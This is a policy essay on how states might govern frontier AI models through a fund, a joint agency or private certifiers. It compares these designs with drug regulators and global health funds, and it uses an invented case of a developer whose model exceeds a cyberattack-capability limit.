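Medicines regulators have faced a milder form of this problem. A company needs approval for important changes to an authorised drug or to how it makes the drug. Flu vaccine makers use a shorter procedure to change the strains, which they do in most years. An AI agency could sort changes in the same way, requiring developers only to report minor ones but to repeat the tests after major ones. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring continuously, instead of certifying a single version. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing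 the AI Frontier (Part II)*, similarly argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release models.

This reply is convincing for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can correct or withdraw them. It fails for models whose weights the company has published, because nobody can recall the copies. Oversight of those models would have to rely almost entirely on approval before release.

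Certifying a company's process can miss faults in its product, as the PIP breast implant fraud showed. An assessor of AI systems would need to test the model itself, sometimes without warning, as well as read the company's procedures.

Oversight that begins at release may also come too late. Tanner and colleagues report that one participant at the July meeting pointed to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that happened while OpenAI researchers were testing unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems, which would cover such cases. Oversight before release has a precedent in medicine, where a company generally needs permission to begin human trials, long before it applies to sell a drug.

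### Can an agency work before anyone agrees on the tests?

A drug trial can compare patients who took the medicine with patients who did not, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that there is no settled science for assessing advanced AI. Models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, results often omit their margin of error, and the industry has no standards for using a result to decide whether to release a model. An AI agency might therefore approve a dangerous model or refuse a harmless one.

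Defenders of an agency can reply that medicines regulators did not wait for agreement on testing methods. The US Congress required proof that drugs work in 1962, 28 years before regulators and companies founded the council that harmonises drug testing across countries. The requirement gave regulators and companies a reason to improve the methods. The EMA still makes some decisions on incomplete evidence, including decisions on cancer drugs.

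That history supports starting early, but it also depends on who carries the burden of proof. A new medicine stays off the market until its maker has made the case for it, whereas most AI models go on sale unless a government stops them. If tests are unreliable, the rule for medicines delays useful products and the rule for AI lets dangerous ones through. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the body should say plainly that its early results deserve only provisional confidence. That is honest, but governments would still have to decide which of these two errors they prefer to risk.

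### An invented case: one duty, three designs

In this invented example, thirty states agree that nobody may release an advanced AI model until independent testers have measured its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model fails if it completes more than 10 of 40 simulated attacks.

A developer called Orrin, which earns $40 billion a year, has built a model that completes 14. Orrin is based in Arden, a powerful member state. Belmar, another member, has a skilled testing institute, while Corvo is poor and has two officials who work on AI.

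The states could carry out this duty in three ways. A **fund** could buy AI services for poorer members such as Corvo if those members kept untested models off their markets. It would buy only from developers that passed testing. A **joint agency** could use staff from the national institutes to assess each model, and every member would have to follow its finding. Or Orrin could choose a **private certifier** from a list that national regulators had approved.

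| Task | Fund | Joint agency | Private certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the rule | The fund's expert panel | A committee with one expert from each state | A standards body, with the certifier filling gaps |
| Equip regulators | The fund trains Corvo's officials | The agency pays national institutes for their work and trains newer ones | Nobody |
| Pay | Donor governments and foundations | Developers, through fees set in the agreement, and member states | Orrin |
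| Check | Testers hired by the fund | Two national teams, working separately | The certifier |
| Punish | The fund stops buying from Orrin, or suspends Corvo's grant | Every member keeps the model off its market | The certifier refuses a certificate, and national regulators may fine Orrin |

The fund refuses to buy the model, and Orrin loses a $20 million contract, or 0.05% of its revenue. The agency's refusal closes markets that provide $24 billion, or 60% of Orrin's revenue, so Orrin has a strong reason to improve its safeguards. Under the private system, Orrin goes to a second certifier that allows less time for each attack, and the model now completes nine of them and passes.

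The figures are arbitrary, but the fund's contract could be 100 times larger and still be only 5% of Orrin's revenue. The second certifier's leniency might also reflect an honest difference in method, since there is little agreement on testing, and a regulator would find that hard to challenge.

### Three shocks

#### The largest funder demands a different rule

Arden wants the limit raised from 10 attacks to 20, which would let Orrin's model pass. Arden provides 40% of the fund's budget and threatens to leave if the board refuses. The board can refuse and cut the training for Corvo's officials, or it can give in. Gavi's response to American pressure over thimerosal suggests that the board would look for a promise vague enough to satisfy Arden.

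The agency depends less on Arden's money because developers pay most of its costs. However, Arden could forbid its companies to give foreign testers early access to their models, which would leave the agency with nothing to test and harm it as much as losing its funding. The private certifier is the best protected against governments because none of them fund it, but the least protected against Orrin, which can send engineers to the committee that writes the standard.

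#### The assessed company pays the fees

Companies already routinely pay the private certifier. If Orrin provides $4 million of the certifier's $20 million annual income, the certifier could lose a fifth of its revenue by honestly refusing to certify Orrin.

Fees are less dangerous for the agency because Orrin cannot take its model to a competing one. The EMA's reliance on fees has had little measured effect on its decisions. That record is only partly reassuring, because hundreds of drug companies pay the EMA, while perhaps five developers would pay an AI agency. If one of them stopped releasing models in the member states, the agency could lose a fifth of its fee income.

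Orrin could influence the fund by donating computing power for Corvo's hospitals. The fund would then have to judge Orrin while its recipients relied on the company's gifts. The fund could copy Gavi's rule that vaccine makers may speak but not vote when the board decides on matters that affect them, but its staff would still know that Orrin had donated the computing power.

#### A member state ignores the finding

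If Corvo lets the model onto its market, the fund can suspend Corvo's grant. That would probably work, but it would also take AI services away from hospitals that had done nothing wrong, much as donors' response to the 2011 fraud reports hurt patients in well-run Global Fund programmes.

Matters are much worse if Arden ignores the finding. The fund gives Arden nothing, so it has nothing to withhold. The agency's other 29 members can keep Orrin out of their markets, but criminals can still use a model released in Arden to attack computers in Belmar. A bad medicine, by contrast, mainly harms patients in the country that approved it. The 30 states also have no equivalent of the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine governments that break EU law. The private certifier has no authority over governments, so it could only refuse Orrin a certificate that Arden did not require.

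The 29 states could threaten to exclude all of Arden's AI companies, but they probably would not stay united. Many of Washington's partners responded to the Fable 5 order by seeking assurances of access, which suggests that they value the models too much to give them up easily.

The joint agency handles a reluctant company best, but none of the designs can control a powerful state that refuses to cooperate. A sensible combination would have an agency assess the models, a fund pay for poorer states to train regulators and send experts to the agency, and private firms do narrow technical checks under contract to the agency. The governments that host the main developers would still have to reach an agreement first.

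### Five design rules

#### Money

Companies should pay for testing but not choose the tester. The agreement should set a fee that the company owes whatever the result. The contrast between the EMA on one side and PIP's private certifiers and the credit rating market on the other supports this rule. Because there are few AI developers, the body should also limit what each one contributes. If fees covered half the budget and five companies paid equally, each would provide 10% of the budget.

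Nguyen and colleagues would go further. They want only funders outside the industry to pay for defining what "safe" means, while companies fund shared testing tools. They also want each company to sign a multiyear agreement covering both money and access to its models, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either.

The drawback is that governments or foundations have to cover the rest of the budget. Taxpayers would pay to supervise some of the world's richest companies, and a legislature could cancel the funding.

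#### Appointments

No single government, company or foundation should choose most of an AI safety body's decision-makers. The EMA's medicines committee has one member from each member state, which makes it harder for one government to protect a national company. An AI safety body could also copy the Global Fund's two voting groups, which prevent either donors or recipients from passing a decision alone.

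FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time. To guard against this, an AI body would need yearly declarations of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff could join a developer.

These restrictions would exclude many of the people best able to test advanced models, because they work for the companies that build them. The EMA warned of a similar problem with rare diseases. Company engineers could still help build the testing tools without judging results. Scholarships in return for public service could train more testers, but that would take years.

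#### Publication

The body should publish its verdict, reasons and methods by a fixed date, but withhold details that would help an attacker. The EMA publishes its reasoning, while the US government keeps its testing framework secret. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want the limits on secrecy settled before the first classified finding, because secrecy tends to expand when its limits are undefined.

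Funders should also agree in advance how they will respond to a damaging report, so that the body is not penalized for its openness as the Global Fund was. Even careful publication carries a security risk, since attackers can learn from a public refusal which model is worth stealing. Outsiders would also have to trust that the classified findings matched the public rating.

#### Appeal

A company should be able to ask different assessors to re-examine a refusal, while the model stays off the market. The EMA changed its opinion on the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab after a re-examination, and a court annulled the refusal of the drug Hopveus. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June.

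People outside the company should also be able to challenge an approval, a right that citizens of countries with Global Fund grants appear to lack. But appeals take time. Lecanemab's authorisation took 27 months, and a developer might replace an AI model sooner than that. AI appeals would have to finish within weeks, which would make them less thorough and favour companies with large legal teams.

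#### Withdrawal of authority

Governments should decide how they will take power back from the body before they hand it over. Its mandate should expire after a fixed period unless members renew it, and at least one other organization should be able to run the same tests. US regulators' long struggle to stop using credit ratings shows how hard it can be to withdraw a role later. The temporary institution that Harris and Deb propose comes closest to following this rule, since its staff would plan their own replacement from the beginning.

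Keeping a substitute ready means paying twice for scarce expertise, and good testers may hesitate to join an organization that could close in five years. An expiry date also lets the largest member threaten to block renewal. Copying the Global Fund's voting rule would reduce that threat by making renewal automatic unless both the states that host developers and the states that only use their models voted to end it. Neither group could then close the body alone, although a member could still leave and withdraw its companies' models.
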